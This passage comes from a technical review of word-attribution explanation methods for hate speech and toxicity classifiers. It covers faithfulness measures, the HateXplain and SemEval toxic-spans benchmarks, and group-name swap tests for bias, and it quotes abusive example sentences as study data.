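The second highlight gets the best possible result on every measure for both classifiers, although A reacts to the two nouns together and B adds points for any mention of immigrants. Good scores on all four measures therefore show that the annotators and the classifier used the same words, but not that they used them for the same reasons.

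Another measure, infidelity, tests the attribution values themselves. It is the average squared difference between the change in score that the attributions predict when words are removed and the actual change. SHAP gives "immigrants" 0.275 and "parasites" 0.625 for both classifiers. Deleting either noun lowers B's score by exactly the predicted amount, but it lowers A's by 0.50 and 0.85 respectively, so both predictions for A are 0.225 too low. Infidelity therefore distinguishes two classifiers whose highlights look identical, and a moderation tool could easily display it as a warning. A simpler check is whether the attributions add up to the change in score, but this doesn't help compare SHAP with Integrated Gradients because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, methods with that property pass automatically.

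Faithfulness measures can contradict one another. In the earlier example of a post with two insults, either insult alone keeps the score at 0.95. A highlight on one of them therefore scores 0 on both sufficiency, where 0 is perfect, and comprehensiveness, where 0 is very poor. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation means about the model, and that whoever uses the explanation has to decide this. A moderator needs sufficiency to find out whether one word was enough to trigger the flag, and comprehensiveness to find out whether the post would have passed without it.

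All of these measures are weakened by deleting words, because this leaves text that nobody would post. When a post is cut to "Immigrants are", the classifier's score may change because the sentence is incomplete as well as because the insult is gone.

Good faithfulness scores also do not guarantee that an explanation will expose a biased classifier. Wang and colleagues tested for racial bias on comments from news sites and found no clear link between an explanation's faithfulness and its ability to reveal bias. Averaging the gradient values for each word sometimes gave more faithful attributions than taking their L2 norm, but it was significantly worse at revealing bias. One reason they give is that faithfulness tests cover every word in a post, while the bias depends on only a few.

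### HateXplain and its successors

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of human rationales for hate speech. Mathew, Saha and colleagues gathered 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network with very little moderation. They searched for posts using lists of abusive and hateful terms, which probably favours open abuse over allusion. They left out posts with links, pictures or videos because annotators might not have had the information needed to judge them.

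The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Of 621 who took part in a pilot, 253 went on to the main task. Selection depended on experience, approval rate and accuracy in classifying the pilot posts, not on knowledge of the communities under attack. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and chose the groups it targeted from a list. If a majority called it hateful or offensive, two or three workers then marked the words that justified the label, on average about 5.5 of the 23 words in a post. Mathew and colleagues excluded the 919 posts that received three different labels.

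The benchmark compares highlights only with the marked words and uses the target labels to measure bias. Since the workers recorded the targets separately, the dataset could also have been used to test whether highlights show whom a post attacks.

Mathew and colleagues then trained several classifiers, some with an extra penalty when the network's attention differed from the human rationales. They took the five highest-scoring words as the highlight and counted it as a match if its IoU with a rationale was above 0.5. The table's "IoU F1" is the F1 score based on these matches. BERT is a transformer, and BiRNN is an older recurrent network. The last row comes from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025).

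| Classifier and explanation | Accuracy | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN trained on rationales, attention | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, attention | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT trained on rationales, attention | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT trained on rationales, LIME | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
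| BERT with Supervised Rational Attention | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The main finding in 2020 was that the most accurate classifier, BERT trained on rationales, did not have the best explanations. Its highlights matched the annotators' less often than those of the much less accurate BiRNN. This is true of plausibility, which measures agreement with annotators, but not of faithfulness in general, because the same BERT classifier had the best comprehensiveness of all when its highlights came from LIME. Its sufficiency was 0.004 with LIME and 0.160 with attention, so these scores depend as much on the explanation method as on the classifier.

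The scoring rule also partly explains the low IoU F1 scores. If annotators marked two words, a five-word highlight that includes both has an IoU of only 0.4, which is below the threshold for a match. Human annotators would also have trouble meeting that threshold. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the average IoU between HateXplain's own annotators was 0.35. It was 0.67 between the two experts who annotated a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians.

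Muscato and colleagues discuss a post that calls supporters of illegal immigration and Islamic refugees "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hate speech and one labelled it offensive. All three marked "immigration" and "islamic", but only one marked "idiot". Researchers usually keep the words that a majority marked, so the official rationale leaves out "idiot", the post's plainest insult. A classifier that Muscato and colleagues trained on such majority rationales highlighted exactly the majority's words and would get a perfect IoU. Yet a reader who saw only "islamic" and "immigration" highlighted could easily think that the post mainly insults Muslims or immigrants, when "idiot" is aimed at liberals. The paper proposes keeping the share of annotators who marked each word, which at least preserves the disagreement.

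Eilertsen and colleagues made the largest advance on plausibility. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention, penalizes one of BERT's attention heads (the parts of the network that compute attention weights) during training for differing from the human rationale. IoU F1 rose to 0.539, and annotators had marked 94 percent of the word pieces the method highlighted. The evidence on faithfulness is mixed, although the researchers call the explanations "more faithful" in their abstract. Sufficiency improved, but comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly lower than for ordinary BERT.

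The paper's own checks suggest why plausibility could rise so much by itself. Training any one head, in any of six layers, gave nearly the same results and hardly changed accuracy. It seems that almost any of these heads can be trained to reproduce the annotators' marks while the rest of the network classifies much as before. Moderators therefore have reason to be wary of highlights that look unusually sensible. The method probably gives them more agreeable highlights, but the gain in IoU F1 is not evidence that the classifier has learned to reason more like the annotators.

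Muscato and colleagues compared this method with Masked Rationale Prediction under several versions of the measures, and neither scored better on all of them. They also found a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Because low sufficiency is the good result, this means that models that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other, although Muscato and colleagues describe the correlation as a trade-off. The finding is compatible with Shanklin and colleagues' examples, which show that the measures can give conflicting results for particular explanations, not that they usually do.

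Rationales now exist for more languages. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists datasets in Vietnamese, Persian, Brazilian Portuguese and mixtures of English with Tamil or Kannada, and *X-MuTeST* added Hindi and Telugu. Researchers can use these datasets to compare highlights with the judgments of people who know the language.

### Toxic spans and the strength of a word list

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a research competition in which 91 teams tried to highlight the words that made news-site comments toxic. The organizers hoped the highlights would help moderators find the objectionable part of a long post quickly and approve or reject the classifier's decision more easily. Up to seven crowdworkers marked each of 10,629 comments, and a character counted as toxic if most of them had marked it. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond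 chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.61 on a first sample of 35 posts.

The scores below are F1 scores over characters, as percentages:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Winning team, trained on marked words | 70.83 |
| Median team | 67.58 |
| Word list built from the marked words | 64.98 |
| BERT classifier explained with SHAP | 59.87 |
| Linear classifier explained with LIME | 59.21 |
| Best word list from outside sources only | 50.98 |
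| Recurrent network explained with attention | 50.07 |
| Random marking | 12.22 |

SHAP and LIME beat the best ready-made word list by about nine points, a respectable result given that the classifiers they explained were trained only on whole comments labelled toxic or not. But a list of words that appeared often in the marked passages of the training data, and rarely outside them, beat every attribution method and came within six points of the winning system. This list takes no account of context, but it scores well because most of the marked passages are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times. A high score on this task therefore mostly shows that a system can find common insults, which moderators can usually find for themselves.

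Comments without any marked words gave the teams the most trouble. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), one team's account, reports that they make up about 6 percent of the data outside the test set. Some are toxic as a whole, such as "liberalism is what smart looks like to stupid people", a joke that a highlight on "stupid" would only partly explain. It is harder to see why "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has no marked words. The instructions may be the cause, because they told workers to highlight nothing either if a comment was not toxic or if the whole comment deserved marking. The data therefore do not distinguish between these opposite judgments.

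Systems received a full score for highlighting nothing in such a comment and zero for highlighting even one character, but many still highlighted something. A moderation tool that always highlights the most negative word will make an allusion look like an ordinary insult, or an acceptable comment look suspicious.

The competition didn't test for the second problem because its comments had all been judged toxic. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) corrects this by adding harmless comments from the same source until they make up half the data, so systems have to recognize when there is nothing to mark. The study also tests them on a second dataset, which better imitates a platform whose users insult one another in different words.

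### The misogyny benchmark

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, compared attribution methods on BERT classifiers for English and Italian tweets. They recommended SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion, a method that removes a word while varying the words around it. They advised against using attention and found gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, inconsistent.

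In one example, the English classifier wrongly labelled "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 0.48. SHAP gave the word by far the highest score in the sentence, at 0.78 on a scale where the absolute values add up to 1. Integrated Gradients gave it −0.20, as if it had counted against the label. A developer who relied on Integrated Gradients here would have missed the word's contribution to the error.

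However, the recommendation is based on a small number of sentences that the researchers chose or wrote themselves, and a footnote explains that the "human expectation" was also theirs, not that of independent annotators. They tested faithfulness by deleting one word at a time, which favors methods that also work by removing words. The Hinglish comparison described earlier used a similar test on many more posts and found Integrated Gradients the most faithful, so the ranking may not hold for other classifiers and languages.

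The single-word test can also mislead. In an abusive tweet with three crude words, SHAP gave the first a score of 0.24, but deleting it changed the probability by only 0.0002. Attanasio and colleagues conclude that the explanation is plausible but unfaithful for that word. They may be right, but if the other two crude words were enough to keep the probability high, deleting the first would barely change the probability even if the classifier had used it, as with the two insults above.

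A more revealing example is an Italian sentence that begins with "p*rca p*ttana", a vulgar exclamation that literally means "pig whore" but is used roughly like "holy sh*t", and continues with a crude remark about a woman's body. The classifier gave the sentence only a 0.03 probability of being misogynous, apparently because it had learned that the exclamation is harmless and this outweighed the remark. Deleting the first word of the exclamation raised the probability by 0.95, and deleting the second raised it by 0.80, so both words were clearly essential to the low score. Yet SHAP gave the first word an attribution of −0.69 and the second −0.01.

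This is probably because the second word is an insult on its own but part of a harmless phrase after the first, so its effects cancel out in SHAP's average. Attanasio and colleagues count this explanation as faithful, and it correctly highlights the first word. But a moderator who doesn't know Italian would see one dark word beside an uncoloured one and have no reason to suspect an idiom, even though the classifier had picked up this piece of cultural knowledge.

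Later work has filled some of the gaps. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) is a software library for comparing explanation methods on transformers, which makes it easier to test more than hand-picked sentences. In *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English*, Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026) tested explanations from three methods with users, including whether people could predict the classifier's output with the help of an explanation (simulatability). This is closer to what a moderator needs than checking whether explanations match what researchers expect, though predicting a classifier's output is still different from judging a post.

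### Spread-out attributions and "contextual sensitivity"

Many recent papers skip these measures and interpret the highlights directly. Dhara and Sheth did so for their toxicity classifier, a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) trained on 20,000 news-site comments. The classifier was 94 percent accurate overall, but its F1 score on toxic comments was only 0.62. Dhara and Sheth reasonably wanted to know what caused the errors.

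They found that SHAP concentrated its scores on a few trigger words, such as insults and political terms, while Integrated Gradients spread them over more of the comment. They interpret this spread as greater "contextual sensitivity" but consider Integrated Gradients harder to read than SHAP.

A spread of scores is weak evidence that one explanation method is more sensitive to context than another. Both methods explain the same classifier, and its sensitivity to context doesn't depend on which method is used. A method could be better only at revealing that sensitivity, and showing this would require comparing its scores with the classifier's behaviour. Dhara and Sheth instead inspected selected cases, and they list the lack of quantitative faithfulness measures as a limitation.

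Their one table of Integrated Gradients scores raises further doubts. It covers a comment that the classifier correctly judged non-toxic, with a probability of 0.997. The word "to" has the third-highest score, 0.165, ahead of "firms" and "suspect", and "http", a fragment of a web address, is also in the top eight with 0.087. Perhaps comments with links really are less often toxic and the classifier learned this. The attribution would then be faithful, but it would reveal a crude shortcut. Alternatively, the scores may come from the attribution method rather than from anything the classifier learned. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines attribution methods' biases toward certain words and positions, using a controlled setting in which the classifier should have learned nothing from either. Deleting "to" and running the classifier again would have been an easy first check.

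The comparison is also uneven. The worked examples for SHAP are comments that the classifier flagged as toxic, while the table for Integrated Gradients covers one it approved, and a calm comment has no insult for any method to highlight. Dhara and Sheth also treat "weak and diffuse" attributions in toxic comments that the classifier missed as a sign that it failed to capture subtle toxicity. If diffuse attributions can mean either that the classifier used the context or that it missed subtle toxicity, a moderator can't learn much from them.

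Muscato and colleagues measure spread separately with the Gini index, which is 0 when all words have equal weight and 1 when a single word has all of it. On HateXplain, the standard version of Supervised Rational Attention had a Gini index of 0.97 and a comprehensiveness of 0.417, while Masked Rationale Prediction had a lower Gini index, 0.63, and a higher comprehensiveness, 0.479. This shows that concentration and faithfulness need separate tests, but it doesn't prove that spread-out highlights are better, because the two classifiers are different.

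### Word tables in cyberbullying research

Cyberbullying papers often present lists of high-scoring words as evidence that a classifier understands context. Kumar is a good example. The classifier combines DeBERTa, another transformer, with scores from VADER, a dictionary-based tool for measuring sentiment, and a second network that makes the final decision. Kumar used gradient-based attributions to find the most influential words and phrases, and sorted them into categories:

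| Category | Word or phrase | Average attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit offensive | stupid | 0.52 |
| Implicit bias | people like you | 0.39 |
| Implicit bias | your kind | 0.36 |
| Targeting pronouns | you | 0.35 |
| Context modifiers | seriously | 0.31 |

Kumar concludes that the classifier "effectively identifies" both explicit abuse and "subtle contextual indicators of cyberbullying". But Kumar added these categories to the classifier's scores. A classifier that had only learned that bullying posts often address someone directly would also give "you" and "people like you" high scores. "People like you" scores only 0.04 more than "you" alone, so it is hard to tell how much the classifier used the other two words.

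Averages are also an odd way to show sensitivity to context, because they combine every context in which a phrase appears. Comparing "people like you" in insults with the same phrase in compliments or in objections to abuse would be more informative. If the classifier distinguished these uses, the phrase should raise the score in insults and raise it much less, or not at all, elsewhere. The false alarm on "People like you make me sick" suggests that it doesn't always do so. The classifier also missed a post that presented discrimination as a plain fact about some people being "naturally better", although according to the table it detects this kind of implicit bias.

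Gradient-based attributions would also leave out part of the effect of an emotional word such as "hate", because VADER looks words up in a dictionary and a gradient can't follow a word's influence through that step. The missing part may be small, since adding VADER raised accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points. LIME, which Kumar used for individual posts, avoids this problem because it can rerun the entire system on each altered post.

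Kumar could have tested the explanations on HateXplain, one of the four datasets, which includes thousands of human rationales. Kumar used it to report accuracy and bias but did not measure IoU, comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Nor did anyone test the explanations with moderators. Finding out whether LIME helps in borderline cases would require an experiment in which people judge such cases with and without the highlights.

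## What a high score on an identity term shows

Suppose a classifier flags "These Muslims disgust me so much" and the highlight shows "Muslims" in dark red. The sentence comes from HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences for hate speech classifiers. A moderator could read the red word in at least three ways. The classifier may have identified Muslims as the people under attack, in which case it must have combined their name with "disgust". It may be biased against the name and score any mention of Muslims higher. Or the word may have appeared alongside abuse in the training data.

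Under the last reading, the score comes from the training data, which often explains the bias. *Lost in Moderation* found that annotators had labelled as hate speech 85 percent of the HateXplain sentences containing a neutral name for a marginalized group. A classifier that flagged all these sentences from the name alone would match the labels 85 percent of the time, so training on such data does little to teach it to tell attacks from mentions.

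Other words that accompany a group's name can cause false alarms too. Google's moderation service wrongly flagged a great many harmless sentences about Muslims, yet replacing the group's name with that of a dominant group hardly changed its scores. The auditors suspect that related words such as "Islam" were responsible, but they could not confirm this. Some false alarms may not come from any particular word. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o flagged contained no offensive term. It also found that adding a prefix that suggested a topic could change language models' false alarm rates.

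A highlight is better evidence of bias if the reader already knows that the sentence is harmless. The auditors of the commercial services examined SHAP highlights for a sample of false alarms, and counted a case as bias if only the group's name was red and the rest of the sentence was neutral. They counted 27 percent of the false alarms from Microsoft's service as bias, and 6 percent of those from Perspective. But the auditors started with sentences that the datasets labelled harmless, whereas a moderator uses the highlight to decide whether a sentence is harmless.

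### Swapping the group name

A more direct test is to replace the name with that of another group and run the classifier again. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measured the average difference $|f(x) - f(x')|$, where $x'$ is the post with a different group name. For a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, the average was 0.140 on short harmless comments. They then tried replacing every group name on a list with the same placeholder, and separately tried penalizing the classifier during training when a swap changed its output. Here are some of the resulting toxicity scores:

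| Sentence | Ordinary classifier | Placeholder | Penalty on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The difference between 0.98 and 0.02 is clear evidence of bias, since nothing else in the sentence changed. But the placeholder classifier passes the swap test perfectly for every name on its list ("Christian" was not on it) and still gives all these harmless sentences 0.61, above the customary threshold of 0.5. Swaps only compare groups with one another, so they can't reveal that a classifier scores sentences about every group too high by the same amount. Detecting this requires replacing the name with a word that doesn't name a group.

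The penalty worked better, reducing the average difference to 0.002 with almost no change in overall performance. But the penalized classifier missed 83 toxic comments with group names that the ordinary one had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary one had missed. In 27 of the 83 cases, one of the researchers judged that swapping the group name should change the label. For example, changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight" removes a common insult.

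A swap is therefore a fair test only if the new sentence deserves the same label. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) discuss a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. Changing "Mexicans" to "Hispanics" should preserve the label, but changing it to "women" should not. They keep only the swaps that GPT-2, a language model, rates at least as likely as the original sentence. This method uses GPT-2's stereotypes, because GPT-2 rates a sentence about terrorism as more likely with "Muslim" in it than with most other group names.

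They also selected 500 posts in which the original name was the most likely of 77 names and removed it. Three annotators then chose the missing name from four options and were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The annotators were among the paper's authors, and the original name ranks first in only 2.9 percent of posts. Still, in posts like these the stereotype provides a good deal of information about the target, which highlighting only the name would not show.

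The result of a swap also depends on which term one uses for a group. Across the commercial services in the audit, "gay" and related terms raised the score by 0.24 on average compared with the dominant group's terms, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. The differences were generally smaller in hateful sentences, where other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum.

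The most recent swap test suggests that the problem has partly reversed. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled each of 421 HateCheck templates with seven groups and gave the resulting sentences to four current language models. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95, but swapping the group changed the verdict on 0.9 to 10.5 percent of the hateful templates, depending on the model. Two models missed hate against women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did not close the gap. Differences in false alarms between groups mostly disappeared when the sentences were identical. Wang and Song traced those differences to reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only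 some groups.

Moderators can't detect this kind of bias from highlights, because a model that treats "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal quarrel doesn't flag the post.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, tried to put the difference between a target and a bias into the explanation itself. They give each word two scores instead of one. Let $a$ be the word, $a'$ a replacement and $c$ a variation of the post, and let $f$ be 1 if the classifier flags the text and 0 if it doesn't. Then

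$$N = P\bigl(f(c_{a \to a'}) = 0 \mid a \in c,\ f(c) = 1\bigr), \qquad S = P\bigl(f(c_{a' \to a}) = 1 \mid a' \in c,\ f(c) = 0\bigr)$$

Necessity, $N$, is the probability that replacing the word in a flagged text removes the flag. Sufficiency, $S$, is the probability that putting the word into an unflagged text gets it flagged. Sufficiency here is a property of a word, and a high value means strong influence, unlike the sufficiency measure for grading highlights, where a low value is good. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity for a hate speech classifier, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but low sufficiency, since just mentioning women isn't hate speech.

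To estimate the two scores, Balkır and colleagues blanked out random parts of a sentence and filled the gaps with a language model, producing about 100 variations for each word. They trained the language model only on harmless posts because it might otherwise have written new abuse around the group's name, which a good classifier would have been right to flag. Filling the gaps avoids the broken sentences that deletion leaves, although the quality of the replacements was mixed.

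One of their classifiers shows why two scores are useful. In "These women disgust me so much", "women" had a necessity of 0.99, and in the same sentence about Muslims, "Muslims" had a necessity of 1. Those scores are almost equal, but the sufficiency of "women" was 0.30, while that of "Muslims" was 1. Replacing "disgust" usually removed the flag from the sentence about women (0.96) but rarely from the one about Muslims (0.20), so the classifier relied much less on the insult when the sentence was about Muslims.

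Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, each with labels either for hate speech or for abuse in general. They calculated the scores on plainly hateful HateCheck sentences about women and Muslims, then counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences such as "I love Muslims". These are the average scores for "Muslims", with the classifiers named after the researchers who collected the data:

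| Classifier | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 96% |

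The two classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson abuse labels are a real version of the made-up classifiers A and B. Their SHAP scores for "Muslims" are almost the same, 0.39 and 0.37, but their sufficiency scores clearly differ, and one flagged 78 percent of the harmless sentences while the other flagged 22 percent.

Across all twelve combinations of classifier and group, the published averages for SHAP still correlate at 0.76 with the false alarm rate, compared with 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.62 for LIME. A high average SHAP score for a group's name is therefore a reasonable warning about a classifier, even though it can badly mislead someone comparing two particular classifiers.

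Necessity helps find the opposite mistake. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups and flagged 37 percent of sentences that abuse objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity and flagged none of them.

A developer could get the same false alarm rates with less computation by running the harmless test sentences directly. But a developer can also compute the two scores for a real post that someone is reviewing. Balkır and colleagues tested the scores only on short, explicit sentences, so it is less clear how well they would work on a long comment full of allusions.

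### Penalizing reliance on group names

If a group's name has too much influence, a developer can try to reduce it during training. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this by adding the squared Sampling-and-Occlusion attributions $\phi(w)$ of 25 group names to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

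where $S$ is the list of names and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier can still use a name in combination with its context, because Sampling-and-Occlusion varies the surrounding words, which largely averages those combinations out of $\phi(w)$.

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful. They then ran it on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the group names, assuming that these articles were not hate speech. The articles that the ordinary classifier wrongly flagged include one that discusses ethnic hatred among Africans.

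| Classifier | F1 on Gab posts | Times articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty ($\alpha = 1$) | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The strong penalty cut false alarms by more than half and hardly affected the detection of hate speech, while deleting the names lowered F1 by more than four points. The gains from the weak penalty are less certain, because results varied by several points between training runs. With posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, there was less room for improvement, and the strong penalty reduced the share of Times articles flagged from 7.7 to 4.6 percent.

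The list of the most influential words also changed. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "jews" by 773, while "infection" rose by 2,556 and "poisoned" by 357. These changes look like progress towards recognizing dehumanizing language, but the rises of "stayed" by 5,606 places and "alive" by 1,013 are harder to interpret that way. Before the penalty, the top twenty also included "nitrous", "niro" and "nihon", probably because they begin with the same letters as a common slur and BERT splits rare words into pieces.

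However, the penalty makes highlights less reliable as a check for bias. It trains the classifier to give group names low attributions, so a pale highlight on "Muslim" afterwards could mean that the bias is gone or only that the explanation no longer shows it. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to give sensitive words low attributions while the predictions stayed biased.

### Finding biased predictions among thousands

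In September 2025, Wang and colleagues published *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, the first large quantitative test of whether word attributions can find biased hate speech predictions. They used comments from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw datasets that mention Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. For classifiers, they fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and prompted three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to judge each comment. They explained the predictions with 16 variants of common attribution methods.

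Their test compares two numbers for each comment. Sensitive token reliance is the attribution of the group word with the largest absolute score. Individual unfairness is the change in the probability of the predicted label when one swaps the group:

$$\text{IU}(x) = \Bigl|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \Bigr|$$

$G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group in the comment, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment with $g$ replaced by $g'$. If a classifier gives a comment about Black people a 0.70 probability of being toxic, and 0.62 when "Black" is replaced with "white", the individual unfairness is 0.08. The fairness correlation is the correlation between reliance and unfairness. Wang and colleagues calculated it separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values.

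These are some results for race on Civil Comments. Qwen3-4B is one of the prompted language models. The last column measures faithfulness, and higher is better.

| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, signs removed | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
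| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.08 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |

Occlusion and the methods that use the L2 norm worked well for BERT, and results were similar for gender, religion and the other dataset. Shortening the word list to "he", "she" and related pronouns barely reduced detection of gender bias. Kernel SHAP's weak results are a concern because SHAP is one of the most popular methods in research on abuse classifiers. For Qwen3-4B, the best correlation was 0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness.

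Occlusion has a built-in advantage in this test because it measures how the output changes when the group's name is deleted, and individual unfairness measures how the output changes when the name is replaced. One could also swap the name directly without using an explanation, which for race requires only one more run of the classifier. An explanation is most useful where good swaps are hard to write, but the test is also least reliable on those comments. For example, a stereotype about Black people may deserve a different label when "Black" is replaced with "white", and the formula would count that difference as unfair.

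Wang and colleagues also ranked 4,000 Qwen3-4B predictions by the L2 norm of the gradient on the group word. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. When they asked the model whether stereotypes had influenced its answers, it answered yes for only 86 predictions, which were fairer than the rest.

Some of the gap between 5.02 and 0.09 may reflect the model's confidence. When a probability is very close to 0 or 1, most small changes to a comment barely move it, and the gradients on all the words tend to be small. Consistent with this explanation, raw attributions worked better in this study than attributions normalized within each comment. A moderation tool that scales its colours within each post would therefore discard part of the signal.

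### Many predictions or one highlight

These results support using attributions to audit a classifier more than reading them one post at a time. An auditor with 10,000 predictions could check those with the highest reliance first and find more biased ones than by choosing at random, even though many individual guesses would be wrong.

If reliance and unfairness both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that, of two comments, the one with higher reliance was also the more unfair about 73 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.32, the figure would be 60 percent, not much better than chance. A moderator usually has only one post to look at, and doesn't know what level of reliance is normal for this classifier and group. Some reliance can also be appropriate, because the word "Muslims" ought to matter in a real attack on Muslims.

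People may still learn something about bias from single highlights. Wang and colleagues asked six annotators to look at explanations for 48 comments and rate how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 for occlusion scores with their signs removed and 0.40 for attention, but only 0.12 for a gradient method that the annotators found the easiest to interpret. The study was small and had no condition without explanations, so the annotators may have based some of their ratings on the comments themselves.

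Attributions did poorly at a different task, choosing between classifiers. Wang and colleagues took seven versions of each fine-tuned classifier and four of each prompted one, most of them treated to reduce bias, and ranked the versions by average reliance across a few hundred comments. No attribution method consistently matched running the swaps at predicting which version would be fairest on new comments. For the prompted models, running the swaps gave a perfect ranking. Attributions probably did worse because treatments against bias also change the attributions, so 0.2 in one version doesn't mean the same as 0.2 in another.

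### Why faithfulness did not predict detection

The two versions of occlusion in the table have the same scores, except that one omits the minus signs. Omitting them reduced comprehensiveness from 13.16 to 0.79, because words that lower the predicted label's probability can then rank among the most important, and deleting those words doesn't reduce that probability. But the fairness correlation rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.66, because individual unfairness also ignores direction. DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through the network, was the most faithful, but its fairness correlation was well below those of both occlusion versions.

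The comprehensiveness test also deletes words, whereas the individual unfairness test replaces one group's name with another. A platform that wants to look for bias should therefore test how well its attribution method detects bias, even if the method has excellent faithfulness scores.

### Classifiers trained to give group names low scores

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on identity terms, much as Kennedy and colleagues had, but chose the penalty's strength based on fairness as well as accuracy. This helped on several measures, most consistently by narrowing the gap between groups in how much toxicity the classifier missed. With Integrated Gradients on BERT, for example, that gap fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points for race, while accuracy fell from 79.0 to 78.0 percent. But the usual complaint about identity terms is that they cause false alarms, and in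 the version tuned to equalize false alarms across groups, the gap in false alarms rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points.

They then checked whether attributions could still find the remaining biased predictions in such classifiers. Occlusion and most L2 methods still worked, in some cases better than before. Attention became much worse, especially if the penalty had been on attention itself. Integrated Gradients also became somewhat worse when the penalty used gradients. An auditor should therefore use a different kind of method from the one used in training.

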